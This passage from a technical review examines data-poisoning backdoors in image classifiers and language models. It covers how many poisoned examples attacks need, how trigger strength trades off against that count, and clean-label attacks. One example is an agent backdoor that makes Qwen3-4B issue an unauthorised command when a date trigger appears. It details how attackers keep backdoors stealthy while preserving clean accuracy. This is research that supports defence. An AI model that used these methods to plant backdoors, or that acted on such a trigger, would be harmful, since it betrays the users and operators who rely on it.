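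In fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues could vary the amount of clean data much more without changing the model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present, using datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. ASR depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed with the amount of clean data. In GPT-3.5-turbo, a backdoor that switched the language to German needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% ASR, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

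They then searched for a formula to fit the Llama results and obtained

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{m}}$$

Solving for the poison count gives

$$m = \frac{\ln \ln n - \ln \ln (0.86/\text{ASR})}{\ln(1/0.86)}$$

Dataset size enters the formula only through $\ln \ln n$, which grows extremely slowly. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises this term from 1.93 to 2.44, so the attacker needs about 3.4 additional poisoned examples to reach any given ASR. If the share were what mattered, the attacker would need a hundred times as many. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit equally well, so this one summarizes the range they tested and is a poor guide to much larger datasets.

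For every poisoned example in the Llama datasets, the researchers also included a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. These refusal examples may have helped the backdoor by showing the model what the trigger changes. Their number always matched the number of poisoned examples, while the clean data that grew a hundredfold were ordinary harmless instructions.

### What the constant count cost on clean inputs

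Souly and colleagues gave a Pythia model five poisoned batches near the end of training, followed by 995 clean ones, and tested this one model on eight standard benchmarks of reasoning and language. Its scores differed from the clean model's by between −1.0 and +0.6 percentage points, with an average difference of −0.04 points. The largest drop was on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. When the researchers re-ran the clean model on that test, its score differed from the published one by 1.5 points, so the drop is weak evidence of harm from poisoning. The 995 clean batches could also have repaired some earlier damage.

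They also tested one Llama model fine-tuned with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000, using 100 questions per benchmark. It scored 75% on a set of easy science questions, while a model fine-tuned without poison scored 50%, so there is no sign that the poison reduced accuracy. The original Llama scored 95%. Both fine-tuned models scored lower partly because fine-tuning had made them worse at answering with the letter of a multiple-choice option.

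### Qwen3-4B: 161 runs with separate counts

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and benign examples separately across 161 fine-tuning runs of Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model. The model worked as an agent, carrying out software tasks by issuing commands. When the date in its instructions fell in a certain year, the backdoor made it add an unauthorised command to the correct one. The researchers counted the backdoor as installed if ASR reached 90%.

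The poison count ran from 25 to 3,181 and the benign count from 795 to 3,181. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, although 750 was 49% of the smallest dataset containing that many. Runs commonly installed it from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Even well above that number, the outcome could depend on the random seed. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign examples, four seeds gave attack success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%.

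Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples determines whether the backdoor installs, and that installation shows no steady trend when runs are grouped by the share of poisoned examples. The second claim is too strong. The backdoor installed in none of the 18 runs with shares below 15% and in all four runs with shares above 65%. The only dip in between, from 22 of 48 runs to 6 of 17, is small enough to be due to chance.

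The runs also differed in training length, because each went through its data twice and a smaller dataset meant fewer updates. A run with few poisoned examples therefore had either a low share of poison or fewer updates, and either could have contributed to the failure. The sweep fits the count hypothesis, but runs with equal numbers of updates would test it better.

The benign examples had a clearer effect on whether the installed backdoor stayed hidden:

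| Benign examples | Runs with an installed backdoor | Of these, runs firing on at most 2% of untriggered requests | Median firing rate without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

With 795 benign examples, the typical model issued the unauthorised command almost every time, whether or not the trigger was present, so its owner would notice quickly. Pallakonda and colleagues place the threshold at equal numbers of poisoned and benign examples. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the benign ones, 31 of 36 backdoors stayed conditional on the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 when they did.

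The model may instead need a certain number of benign examples, whatever the amount of poison. In the table, 34 of the 35 runs with at least 1,988 benign examples stayed conditional, compared with only 4 of the 28 runs with fewer. This threshold separates the runs better than comparing the two counts does, but it comes from these same results and would need testing on new runs.

With enough benign data, poisoning did not reduce accuracy on untriggered requests. A poisoned Qwen3-4B issued the right command on 88.0% of them, compared with 87.7% for a model trained only on the benign half of the data.

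### Clean data can also create a backdoor

Both hypotheses assume that clean data either dilute the poison or have no effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which the backdoor appeared only when clean data were added. They instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts containing the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and a model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that Qwen3-8B had written without the German instruction, in response to prompts with other names or none, the new model answered in German on 72% of test prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

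Longer training did not explain the change, since training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps had no effect. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists, still without clean ones, gave an ASR of at most 4%. ASR can fall as the share of poisoned lists rises. In datasets of 30,000 lists, it was 0% with no poison, 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and 0% when all were.

A small experiment with handwritten digits illustrates the reason. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The rest of the training set was correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. A network can fit these data by learning that the shapes 0 to 4 mean "7", without using the patch. Their network labelled only 9.8% of patched test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as "7". The researchers then added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch.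 Shape alone no longer predicted the label, and the rate rose to 60.5%.

Their regression model expresses this with two weights, one for the task and one for the trigger. Poisoned examples always contain both, so they fix only the sum:

$$w_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{trigger}} = 1$$

Many pairs of weights satisfy this, and the usual penalty on large weights can favour assigning most of the effect to $w_{\text{task}}$. Clean examples of the same task add the condition $w_{\text{task}} = 0$, which forces $w_{\text{trigger}} = 1$.

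The same reasoning could explain the Qwen3-4B sweep. With too few benign examples, the agent would link the unauthorised command to the task and issue it on every request of that kind. Clarke and colleagues tested their model on conversation rather than number lists, so they could not have seen an effect linked to the task. Most image experiments would miss this effect because their training sets already contain thousands of clean images from every class. Clarke and colleagues also found that the attack needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, however many clean ones there are.

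### Why 23 examples in one case and 1,000 in another

A count that barely changes with the dataset can still differ greatly between experiments:

| Experiment | Effect of the trigger | Poisoned examples needed | Clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, training from scratch | Gibberish | 250 (100 failed) | 6 to 260 billion tokens |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | Answers in German | 50 to 90 | 1,000 to 100,000 examples |
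| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, 1.5 billion parameters | Wrong one-word label | About 23 | 546 examples |
| The same study, 7 billion parameters | Wrong one-word label | At most 15 | 546 examples |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Extra command | At least 750, often over 1,000 | 795 to 3,181 examples |

The definitions of success differ, but not by enough to explain a fortyfold gap. The LoRA study kept its clean data fixed, so it shows how low the count can be but not whether the count matters rather than the share.

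Single studies show several reasons why the threshold varies. In GPT-3.5-turbo, changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, raised the threshold from 20 poisoned examples to 90. The base model also matters. With five poisoned examples, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reports an ASR of 58% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0% for the smaller one. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, 25 examples gave an average ASR of 71%, but one of the three seeds reached only about 30%. A different trigger phrase lowered the average at 25 examples from 100% to 79%.

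The number of trainable weights also affected ASR. Halving the rank of the adapter, which halves its weights, cut ASR at 25 examples from 100% to 53%. Clean accuracy stayed between 95.4% and 96.6% at every rank. The test set has only 116 prompts, though, so a single mistake changes accuracy by 0.9 points and a small loss could go unnoticed.

The remaining gap probably comes from what the model has to learn. Changing one word to another after a rare phrase is simple, but the Qwen3-4B agent had to produce an extra command, keep the rest of its behaviour normal, and tell one year from another in otherwise identical conversations. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more poison. The agent results suggest that they do, but no one has varied complexity while holding the model, the trigger and the training constant.

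### A proof for a single poisoned example

In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved that one poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor under certain conditions. Their attacker does not see the training data but knows the number of examples $n$, a bound $R$ on their length as vectors, the training method and a bound $B$ on the model's scores.

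Take a linear classifier $f$, which assigns an input $x$ the score $f^\top x$ and chooses the target class if the score is at least zero. Training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_i f^\top x_i\big)$$

where each label $y_i$ is 1 or −1 and $C$ sets the weight of the errors. The poisoned example has length $r$, label 1 and a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to every training example, so the cosine of the angle stays below some small $\tau$.

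At the minimum, $f$ is a weighted sum of the training examples, with no weight larger than $C$. Together the clean examples can push $f$ against the poisoned direction by at most $Cn\tau R$. Suppose that training left the poisoned example $x_p$ with a score below 1. It would then have the full weight $C$ and push the other way by $Cr$, so that

$$f^\top x_p \ge Cr\,(r - n\tau R)$$

If $r$ is large enough, the right-hand side exceeds 1, which contradicts the assumption. The poisoned example must therefore score at least 1. The attacker's trigger adds $B$ times that example to an input, which raises the score by at least $B$. Since no clean score is below $-B$, every triggered input is classified as the target class.

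For ReLU networks, in which each unit outputs zero for negative values, the proof shows that the poisoned example stays distinguishable from the clean data as it passes through the layers. The proof requires very wide layers whose weights stay close to their random starting values, and no bias terms (constants added to a unit's input). Without biases, multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so a strong enough trigger overwhelms the original image. Most practical networks do not meet these conditions.

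The proof also covers clean performance. If the clean data never use the poisoned direction, just as clean MNIST digits never use the dark corner, the linear classifier splits into a clean part and a poisoned part that do not interact, so it makes the same predictions on clean inputs as a clean model. For other data, Peinemann and colleagues bound the expected error on clean inputs, measured against the best possible predictor, by $1/(1 - 1/n)$ times the error on the poisoned mixture. With $n = 50,000$ examples, that factor is 1.00002. The bound is useful only if the network learns the mixture well, and it does not directly compare the network with a clean one. In their experiments, clean performance fell modestly in some cases.

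The bound requires $r$ to exceed $n\tau R$, so the single poisoned example must get longer as the dataset grows. For a linear classifier on CIFAR-10, $\tau$ would be about 0.09, and the poisoned example would have to be over 4,000 times as long as the longest training image. In practice, a much shorter example was enough. For a network that separated CIFAR-10's animals from its vehicles, the poisoned example was no longer than the longest clean image. But the trigger at test time was about four times that length, which would push pixels far beyond black or white. Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether anyone would notice. They keep the count at one by making the trigger stronger. Budget curves, which relate trigger strength to poisoning rate, offer a more general explanation of near-constant counts.

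### Clean accuracy as datasets grow

If the number of poisoned examples stays constant while the dataset grows, the poisoning rate approaches zero, and any damage that depends on the rate should shrink too.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured such damage in language models trained from scratch. They corrupted a share $\varepsilon$ of the training text and compared perplexity on clean text with that of a matched clean model. The relative increase roughly followed a power law, $\Delta \approx k\varepsilon^a$. With a fixed poison count this becomes

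$$\Delta \approx k\left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^{a}$$

so ten times as much data would divide the damage by $10^a$. That is a factor of 10 if $a = 1$ and 100 if $a = 2$.

Applying this to backdoors takes some extrapolation, because Halder and colleagues did not implant a backdoor and used higher poisoning rates than most attacks do. Both $k$ and $a$ also increased with model size, so constants from a small model may be wrong for a large one. Still, the direction agrees with the flat benchmark scores of the poisoned Pythia model. On this evidence, a backdoor in a larger training set should reduce clean accuracy less on average.

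A model can perform well on clean inputs on average and still fail on those that resemble the trigger. When Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, it stayed in English on ordinary text but sometimes switched to German after a phrase that only resembled the trigger. Further training on clean data quickly corrected this.

No one has directly measured the drop in clean accuracy across a wide range of dataset sizes at a fixed poison count. The benchmark tests by Souly and colleagues cover one Pythia and one Llama model, and the largest model they trained from scratch has 13 billion parameters. They also used conspicuous strings of text as triggers, so it is unknown whether the number of poisoned examples needed would stay as constant for a trigger that is harder to see.

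## What does a smaller or fainter trigger cost?

An attacker can make a trigger harder to see by shrinking or fading it. In the experiments below, every poisoned example has the same trigger and a wrong label, as in the BadNets attack.

### Size, transparency and blending

A trigger's size is the number of pixels it covers or, for a square patch, its width as a share of the image's width. To fade a trigger, the attacker mixes it with the picture underneath. If a covered pixel $i$ has brightness $x_i$ in the clean image and $k_i$ in the trigger pattern, its brightness in the blended image is

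$$x'_i = \alpha k_i + (1-\alpha)\,x_i$$

Pixels outside the trigger keep their values. The blend ratio $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no trigger) to 1 (an opaque trigger), and transparency is $1-\alpha$. Each covered pixel changes by $\alpha(k_i - x_i)$. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a blend ratio of 0.02 therefore changes a pixel by at most 5 levels, and a ratio of 0.2 changes it by at most 51.

One way to measure the strength of the whole trigger is the length of the change as a vector:

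$$\lVert x'-x\rVert = \alpha\sqrt{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{trigger}}(k_i-x_i)^2}$$

Halving the blend ratio halves the L2 norm of the trigger's change to the image, while halving the covered area divides it by only about 1.4. The image under the trigger also matters. Abad and colleagues found that white squares worked in the dark corners of MNIST images, while black squares, which change almost nothing there, mostly failed.

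### Faint in training, stronger in use

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) introduced blended triggers. They trained a nine-layer face-recognition network on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people and added between 115 and 1,154 poisoned faces, all labelled as one target person. The trigger was either a Hello Kitty cartoon or a pattern of random noise, blended into the whole image. They used a low blend ratio in the training images, which someone might inspect, and usually a higher one at test time. A triggered face counted as a success only if the network named the target person with confidence above 85%.

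These are their results for the random pattern, in per cent. The network without a backdoor had a clean accuracy of 97.83%.

| Blend ratio in training | Poison count | Clean accuracy | ASR at test ratio 0.1 | ASR at test ratio 0.2 | ASR at test ratio 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 115 | 97.81 | 3.4 | 38.5 | 68.9 |
| 0.1 | 230 | 97.59 | 8.7 | 53.8 | 96.7 |
| 0.1 | 577 | 97.49 | 28.0 | 85.9 | 99.9 |
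| 0.1 | 1,154 | 96.91 | 44.9 | 95.6 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 115 | 97.82 | 1.8 | 53.7 | 97.4 |
| 0.2 | 230 | 97.90 | 5.1 | 74.7 | 99.9 |
| 0.2 | 577 | 97.73 | 6.8 | 75.0 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 1,154 | 97.72 | 14.2 | 93.2 | 100 |

The last column gives a price for a fainter training trigger. With 115 poisoned faces, lowering the training ratio from 0.2 to 0.1 cut ASR from 97.4% to 68.9%. Doubling the poison count to 230 brought it back to 96.7%. To estimate the count that would give exactly 97.4%, one can assume that the log-odds of success, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the count between 230 and 577:

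$$\ln m = \ln 230 + \frac{3.64-3.39}{6.64-3.39}\,\ln\frac{577}{230}, \qquad m \approx 250$$

At this test strength, an attacker who halved the strength of the training trigger needed a little over twice as many poisoned faces. The estimate is rough because Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs for these settings.

When the trigger was fainter at test time, the attacker needed more poisoned faces. With a training ratio of 0.1, 230 poisoned faces gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 96.7% at a test ratio of 0.5. At a test ratio of 0.2, which made the trigger 2.5 times fainter, about five times as many poisoned faces (1,154) gave an ASR of 95.6%.

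A fainter training trigger can raise ASR when the test trigger is also faint. With 1,154 faces and a test ratio of 0.1, ASR was 44.9% for the fainter training trigger and 14.2% for the stronger one. With 115 Hello Kitty images and a test ratio of 0.2, ASR was 83.0% at a training ratio of 0.02 and 75.4% at 0.05. A network trained only on strong triggers probably doesn't have to learn to respond to weak ones. The twofold penalty for a fainter training trigger is therefore specific to a strong test trigger.

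The effect of fading a trigger also depends on its pattern. Chen and colleagues used glasses as triggers so that a person could wear them in front of a camera. With opaque, medium-sized glasses in the training images, 57 poisoned faces gave an ASR of about 90% for both purple sunglasses and thin black frames. When they faded the training glasses to a blend ratio of 0.2, 57 faces were still enough for the sunglasses, but 115 faces with the black frames reached only 22%. The black frames needed roughly ten times as many poisoned faces as the sunglasses. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face.

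### Transparency in TrojanZoo

Pang and colleagues varied trigger transparency, $\alpha$, across eight attacks on CIFAR-10. Their printed formula weights the trigger pattern by $\alpha$, as the blending formula above does, but they call $\alpha$ transparency, and in their results 0 means opaque. Their $\alpha = 0.8$ is therefore a faint trigger, with a blend ratio of 0.2.

With a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, the ASR of most attacks fell sharply once transparency exceeded 0.6. The ASR of BadNets fell from about 94% with an opaque patch to 72% at a transparency of 0.8. An attack that moves the trigger to a random position in each image dropped to about 10%. Two attacks stayed close to 100%. One trains the network to give triggered images the same internal features as the target class, and the other adjusts the trigger and the network together. Both need control over the training process, so someone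 who can only tamper with data can't use them.

Because Pang and colleagues capped the drop in clean accuracy at 3%, any further loss from a faint trigger had to appear as a lower attack success rate (ASR). The sharp fall in ASR beyond 0.6 is therefore what an attacker loses by using a fainter trigger while protecting clean accuracy. We cannot infer from it how much accuracy the network would lose if the attacker required the same ASR with a fainter trigger.

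They also found that more complex data need a larger or more opaque trigger. On ten classes of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, BadNets had an ASR of 90% with an opaque 3-by-3 patch but only 11% with a 7-by-7 patch at a transparency of 0.8. Some of this difficulty may come from the images' size rather than their complexity. A 7-by-7 patch covers 0.1% of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, while a 3-by-3 patch covers 0.9% of a CIFAR-10 image.

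The arrangement of a trigger's pixels, as well as their number and transparency, affects how easily a network learns it. When Pang and colleagues scattered the nine trigger pixels at random instead of placing them in a square, the ASR of BadNets rose from 72% to 98%. They suggest that scattering gives an attack more room to optimise its trigger, but BadNets uses a fixed trigger that it doesn't optimise.

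### Does size matter more than the poisoning rate?

Pang and colleagues found that trigger size had little effect on ASR. Enlarging the patch from 2 by 2 to 5 by 5 pixels, at a transparency of 0.8, raised ASR by less than ten points for most attacks. Opaque single-pixel triggers often reached an ASR above 95% when clean accuracy was allowed to drop by up to 5%.

Abad and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. At a poisoning rate of 1% on CIFAR-10, widening a black corner square from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised ResNet's ASR from 40% to more than 90%. The wider square covers 1.8 times the area, but the length of the change grows by only a third. With the square in another corner, GoogLeNet's ASR rose from about 10% to more than 80%. On MNIST, AlexNet's ASR stayed near 10% with squares of 4% and 6% but rose as high as 80% with some squares of 8%.

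They concluded that trigger size affects the attack success rate more than the poisoning rate does. Such a ranking depends on how far each quantity varies, but the ranges here are comparable. The trigger's area quadrupled when it grew from 4% to 8% of the width, and the poisoning rate also quadrupled, from 0.5% to 2%.

The two studies' results probably differ because their networks were trained differently. Abad and colleagues kept most layers of three of their four networks frozen, so a small square could serve as a trigger only if features learned from other photographs already responded to it. In TrojanZoo, the attacker retrains the network on triggered images, so its early layers can learn to detect even a tiny patch. If this is right, the minimum trigger size depends as much on the training method as on the trigger. Varying trigger size with and without frozen layers would test this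 explanation.

### Longer and shorter sentences

In text, the nearest equivalent of trigger size is the number of words. *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (Dai and Chen, 2019) measured the effect of trigger length on an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. The network classified film reviews as positive or negative. Dai and Chen inserted a trigger sentence into 50 to 500 negative reviews, labelled those reviews positive and mixed them into a training set of 10,000. The table gives the ASR in per cent, averaged over five runs.

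| Poisoning rate | 5-word trigger | 10-word trigger | 15-word trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 57.5 | 72.6 | 78.4 |
| 1% | 82.0 | 90.3 | 95.5 |
| 2% | 96.8 | 98.2 | 98.3 |
| 3% | 99.3 | 99.1 | 99.7 |

The 15-word trigger sentence reached an ASR of 95.5% with 100 poisoned reviews, and the 5-word sentence reached 96.8% with 200. Cutting the trigger to a third of its length required up to twice as many poisoned examples. At poisoning rates of 3% and above, length made almost no difference because the ASR for all three triggers had already levelled off.

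All three sentences began with the same five words, so the longer ones gave the network extra words to recognise. However, length is a poor measure of how suspicious a sentence looks, since a long remark about a trip to the cinema fits easily into a film review. Dai and Chen inserted the trigger sentence at random positions in the training reviews, sometimes in the middle of another sentence, but imagined that an attacker would later place it where it made sense. The trigger was therefore easier to notice in their training reviews than in the inputs an attacker would use, whereas in the face experiments it was usually fainter in the training images.

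### Does a faint trigger lower clean accuracy?

In the results so far, a weaker trigger has meant a lower ASR or more poisoned examples. It is harder to tell whether a weaker trigger also lowers the network's clean accuracy, because few experiments change only the trigger's strength.

The text experiment showed no sign of such a loss. Averaged over the six poisoning rates, clean accuracy was 84.0% for both the 5-word and 10-word triggers and 84.2% for the 15-word trigger. Within the 5-word results, accuracy varied by 0.9 points with no steady trend.

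Abad and colleagues report clean accuracy for each poisoning rate but average it over all trigger sizes. Their standard deviations still put a limit on the effect. If three equally common sizes have average accuracies that span a range $r$, those differences alone produce a standard deviation of at least $r/\sqrt{6}$. For GoogLeNet on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 2%, the standard deviation was 0.196 points, so

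$$r \le \sqrt{6}\times 0.196 \approx 0.5 \text{ points}$$

The limit for ResNet is 0.9 points. Trigger size could have had a small effect on clean accuracy in these networks, but not a large one.

The face-recognition results suggest that training with a fainter trigger lowers clean accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested two training ratios for each pattern at four poison counts, producing eight pairs of networks that differ only in how faint the training trigger was. In all eight, the network with the fainter trigger had the lower clean accuracy. If each pair were a coin toss, all eight would go the same way only once in 128 times.

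The largest gap was between two networks trained with 1,154 Hello Kitty images. Clean accuracy was 97.2% at a training ratio of 0.05 and 95.6% at 0.02, a difference of about 209 of the 12,830 test images. Variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gap, because ten other networks, each trained with five poisoned images of a different kind, ranged only from 97.50% to 97.85%. The target person accounts for only ten test images, so the network trained at 0.02 must have misclassified many images of other people. A face blended with 2% of a cartoon is almost an ordinary photograph with the wrong label. If the network often failed to detect the trigger at that strength, those labels would have acted like the random wrong labels that did so much damage in Khan and Abusaqer's experiment.

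Not every faint trigger lowered clean accuracy. With the glasses, it stayed between 97.5% and 98.0% whether the training images showed them opaque or at a blend ratio of 0.2.

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of trigger strength by training a ResNet-18 to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart, with 5% of the data poisoned, and varying only the strength of a 2-by-2-pixel corner trigger in the training images. Averaged over 25 runs, clean accuracy rose as the trigger became stronger. ASR was highest at an intermediate strength, which fits the earlier finding that a stronger training trigger can work less well when the test trigger is weak. The experiment covers only two classes and one fairly high poisoning rate. The effect on clean accuracy may be tiny at low rates, since *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik,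 2026) derives from a simplified model that clean accuracy hardly changes when few examples are poisoned, whatever the trigger's strength.

Flynn and colleagues held the poisoning rate fixed, but an attacker who fades the trigger would normally add poisoned examples to keep ASR up. One pair of networks in the random-pattern results allows this comparison, because their ASRs were nearly the same. The network with 115 poisoned faces at a training ratio of 0.2 had a clean accuracy of 97.82%, and the one with 230 faces at a ratio of 0.1 had 97.59%. The difference of 0.23 points, about 30 test images, is smaller than the spread among the ten networks with five poisoned images each.

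## What does it cost to leave the labels correct?

A clean-label attack adds the trigger only to real birds, and the corner patch from the BadNets attack works badly that way. Turner and colleagues found that about 75 poisoned CIFAR-10 images were enough when the labels were wrong. When they put the patch on correctly labelled images, even 1,250 of them (a quarter of the target class) gave an ASR above 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes. For most classes, then, the attack needed more than 16 times as many images when the labels were correct.

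### The trigger competes with the bird

Training changes a network most through the examples it gets wrong. Let $p$ be the probability that the network gives to an example's label and $s$ the score of that label before the network converts scores to probabilities. The usual loss is $-\ln p$, and each example pushes $s$ upwards with a force of

$$-\frac{\partial(-\ln p)}{\partial s} = 1-p$$

If the trigger contributes to the "bird" score, the same factor $1-p$ scales the push on that contribution. For a truck labelled "bird", $p$ might be 0.01, so the push is 0.99. A real bird that the network already recognises with $p = 0.95$ gives a push of 0.05, about a twentieth as much. This push fades as the network gets better at recognising birds, while the truck's lasts until the network has learned the trigger.

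The regression model of Clarke and colleagues gives the same result. Fitting the poisoned bird examples requires $w_{\text{bird}} + w_{\text{trigger}} = 1$, and fitting the thousands of bird examples without a trigger requires $w_{\text{bird}} = 1$, so $w_{\text{trigger}} = 0$.

If this explanation is right, the trigger should work better when the poisoned birds don't look much like other birds. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and triggers from the *Narcissus* attack. ASR averaged 13% when the poisoned images were typical of the target class, 56% when they were random and 90% when they were the least typical. In *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), poisoning 500 hard images instead of random ones raised the ASR of a patch from 37%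 to 82%. Clean accuracy was 94.4% with the random images and 95.0% with the hard ones.

Even after training, the trigger competes with an image's real features. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, poisoned 300 images with a trigger that changed no pixel by more than 8 of 255 levels. Their ASR was 14%, but they seem to count images that already belong to the target class, since they treat 10% as the floor. Without those images, it would be about 5%. Yet when they put the trigger alone on a plain grey background, the network chose the target class 93% of the time. It had apparently learned the trigger, but the features of a real truck or frog outweighed it. They did not test a clean network on the same grey images, which it might also have classified as the target class, airplanes, because airplanes often appear against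 plain sky.

According to *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023), this competition is also why most sample-specific triggers fail with correct labels.

### Making the birds harder to recognise

Turner and colleagues made the trigger useful by making the poisoned birds harder for a network to recognise. One method used an image-generating network to move each bird slightly towards another class. The other added a faint disturbance that misleads a separately trained network. They limited both changes so that a person would still see a correctly labelled bird. For the disturbance, the limit is about 5 levels per colour value when spread over the whole image.

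With 75 poisoned images, the perturbation raised ASR above 50% for half of the target classes. Larger perturbations raised ASR further but made the labels less believable. An attacker who keeps the labels correct in this way has to alter each image twice, once to make the bird harder to recognize and once to add the trigger.

To check that the network relied on the patch, Turner and colleagues tracked the network's loss on 300 poisoned images during training. With the patch, the loss was about as low as on clean images, and often lower, but without it the loss stayed high until the end.

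Making the images too hard to classify also weakens the attack. When Turner and colleagues added random noise to the bird images before applying the patch, a little noise usually helped, but a lot made the attack ineffective. They suggest that when the noise hides most of the bird, the model can classify the training image correctly by learning only a weak link between the patch and the label, which is too weak to override a clear picture of a truck. Their image-generating method produced blurry birds, which may be why it worked less well than adversarial perturbations.

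Other researchers have needed far more images for attacks of this kind. *COMBAT* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports an ASR of 66% for Turner's attack with 2,500 poisoned images, which is half the target class, and below 1% with 25. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* reports that two clean-label attacks reached only 48% and 2% with a tenth of the target class poisoned, so its main experiments poisoned half. Differences in training may explain part of the gap. Turner and colleagues found that a patch in one corner became almost useless when training included random flips and crops, whereas a patch repeated in all four corners worked better than before.

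### Faint in training, strong in use

Turner and colleagues then tested fainter patches, using dogs as the target class. They compared the full black-and-white pattern with brightness shifts of 64, 32 and 16 levels. The fainter patches failed with 75 poisoned images (1.5% of the class) but worked with 300 (6%). At the higher count, each halving of the shift from 64 to 16 levels lowered ASR by roughly the same number of points. Going from 64 levels to the full pattern made little difference.

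For this class, fading the patch raised the number of images needed from at most 75 to somewhere between 75 and 300, the next count they tested.

An attacker can also poison the training data with a faint patch and use a stronger one to trigger the backdoor. Turner and colleagues tested networks trained on the faint 16-level patch with both that patch and the full-strength one. Wherever the faint patch had an ASR above 20%, the full patch raised it to essentially 100%.

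These networks had never trained on the full patch, so they must have learned to give the target class a higher score as the pattern gets stronger. In the simple model from earlier, a triggered image flips to the target class when the trigger's push $c$ exceeds the image's margin $g(x)$. When the trigger changes pixels by 16 levels, $c$ might exceed the margin of one image in five. The full pattern changes a mid-grey pixel by about 128 levels, eight times as much. If $c$ grows in proportion, it will exceed almost every margin.

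A low attack success rate with a faint trigger is therefore poor evidence that the network has failed to learn the trigger. Yu and colleagues' test on grey backgrounds also supports this. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes another clean-label attack that uses a nearly invisible trigger in training and a stronger one afterwards.

### Two bounds on the error

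Yu and colleagues proved one bound on the errors that a clean-label attack causes on clean images and another on how often the trigger fails. Let $q$ be the share of the target class that the attacker poisons, $n$ the size of the training set and $K$ the number of classes. Let $e_{\text{train}}$ be the network's error rate on the poisoned training set and $e_{\text{clean}}$ its error rate on new clean images. For every network of width $W$ and depth $D$,

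$$e_{\text{clean}} \le \frac{4-2q}{1-q}\,e_{\text{train}} + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{K W^2 D^2}{n(1-q)^2}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n(1-q)}}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta-O(1/n)$, where $O$ hides constant factors. The proof finds a subset of the untouched images that is a fair sample of what the network will meet later, and applies a standard bound to it. This subset shrinks as the attacker poisons more of the target class. The bound makes no demands on the trigger, which matters only through its effect on the training error.

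The factor in front of $e_{\text{train}}$ is 4.5 when the attacker poisons 20% of the class and 12 at 80%. It becomes infinite at 100%, where no clean examples of the class remain. When Turner and colleagues added the trigger to all 5,000 images of the target class, the network misclassified every image of that class that lacked the trigger.

However, this is only an upper bound on the error, so the error itself may not rise when the bound does. The bound is also very loose. For a modest network with $W = 100$ and $D = 10$ on CIFAR-10, the first square root is about 14, but an error rate can't exceed 1. Unless the hidden constant is tiny, the bound is informative only for much larger datasets.

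The bound on trigger failures needs three conditions. Let $v(x)$ be the change that the trigger makes to image $x$. Let $p_t$ and $\tilde p_t$ be the probabilities that a clean network and the backdoored network assign to the target class $t$, and let $d = \tilde p_t - p_t$.

- The trigger hides the class from a clean network: on images of the target class, the average of $p_t(x+v(x))$ is at most $\varepsilon$.
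- The trigger looks similar on all classes: for any set $A$ of possible changes, $P(v(x)\in A \mid y\neq t) \le \lambda\,P(v(x)\in A \mid y=t)$, with $\lambda \ge 1$. A fixed pattern has $\lambda = 1$.
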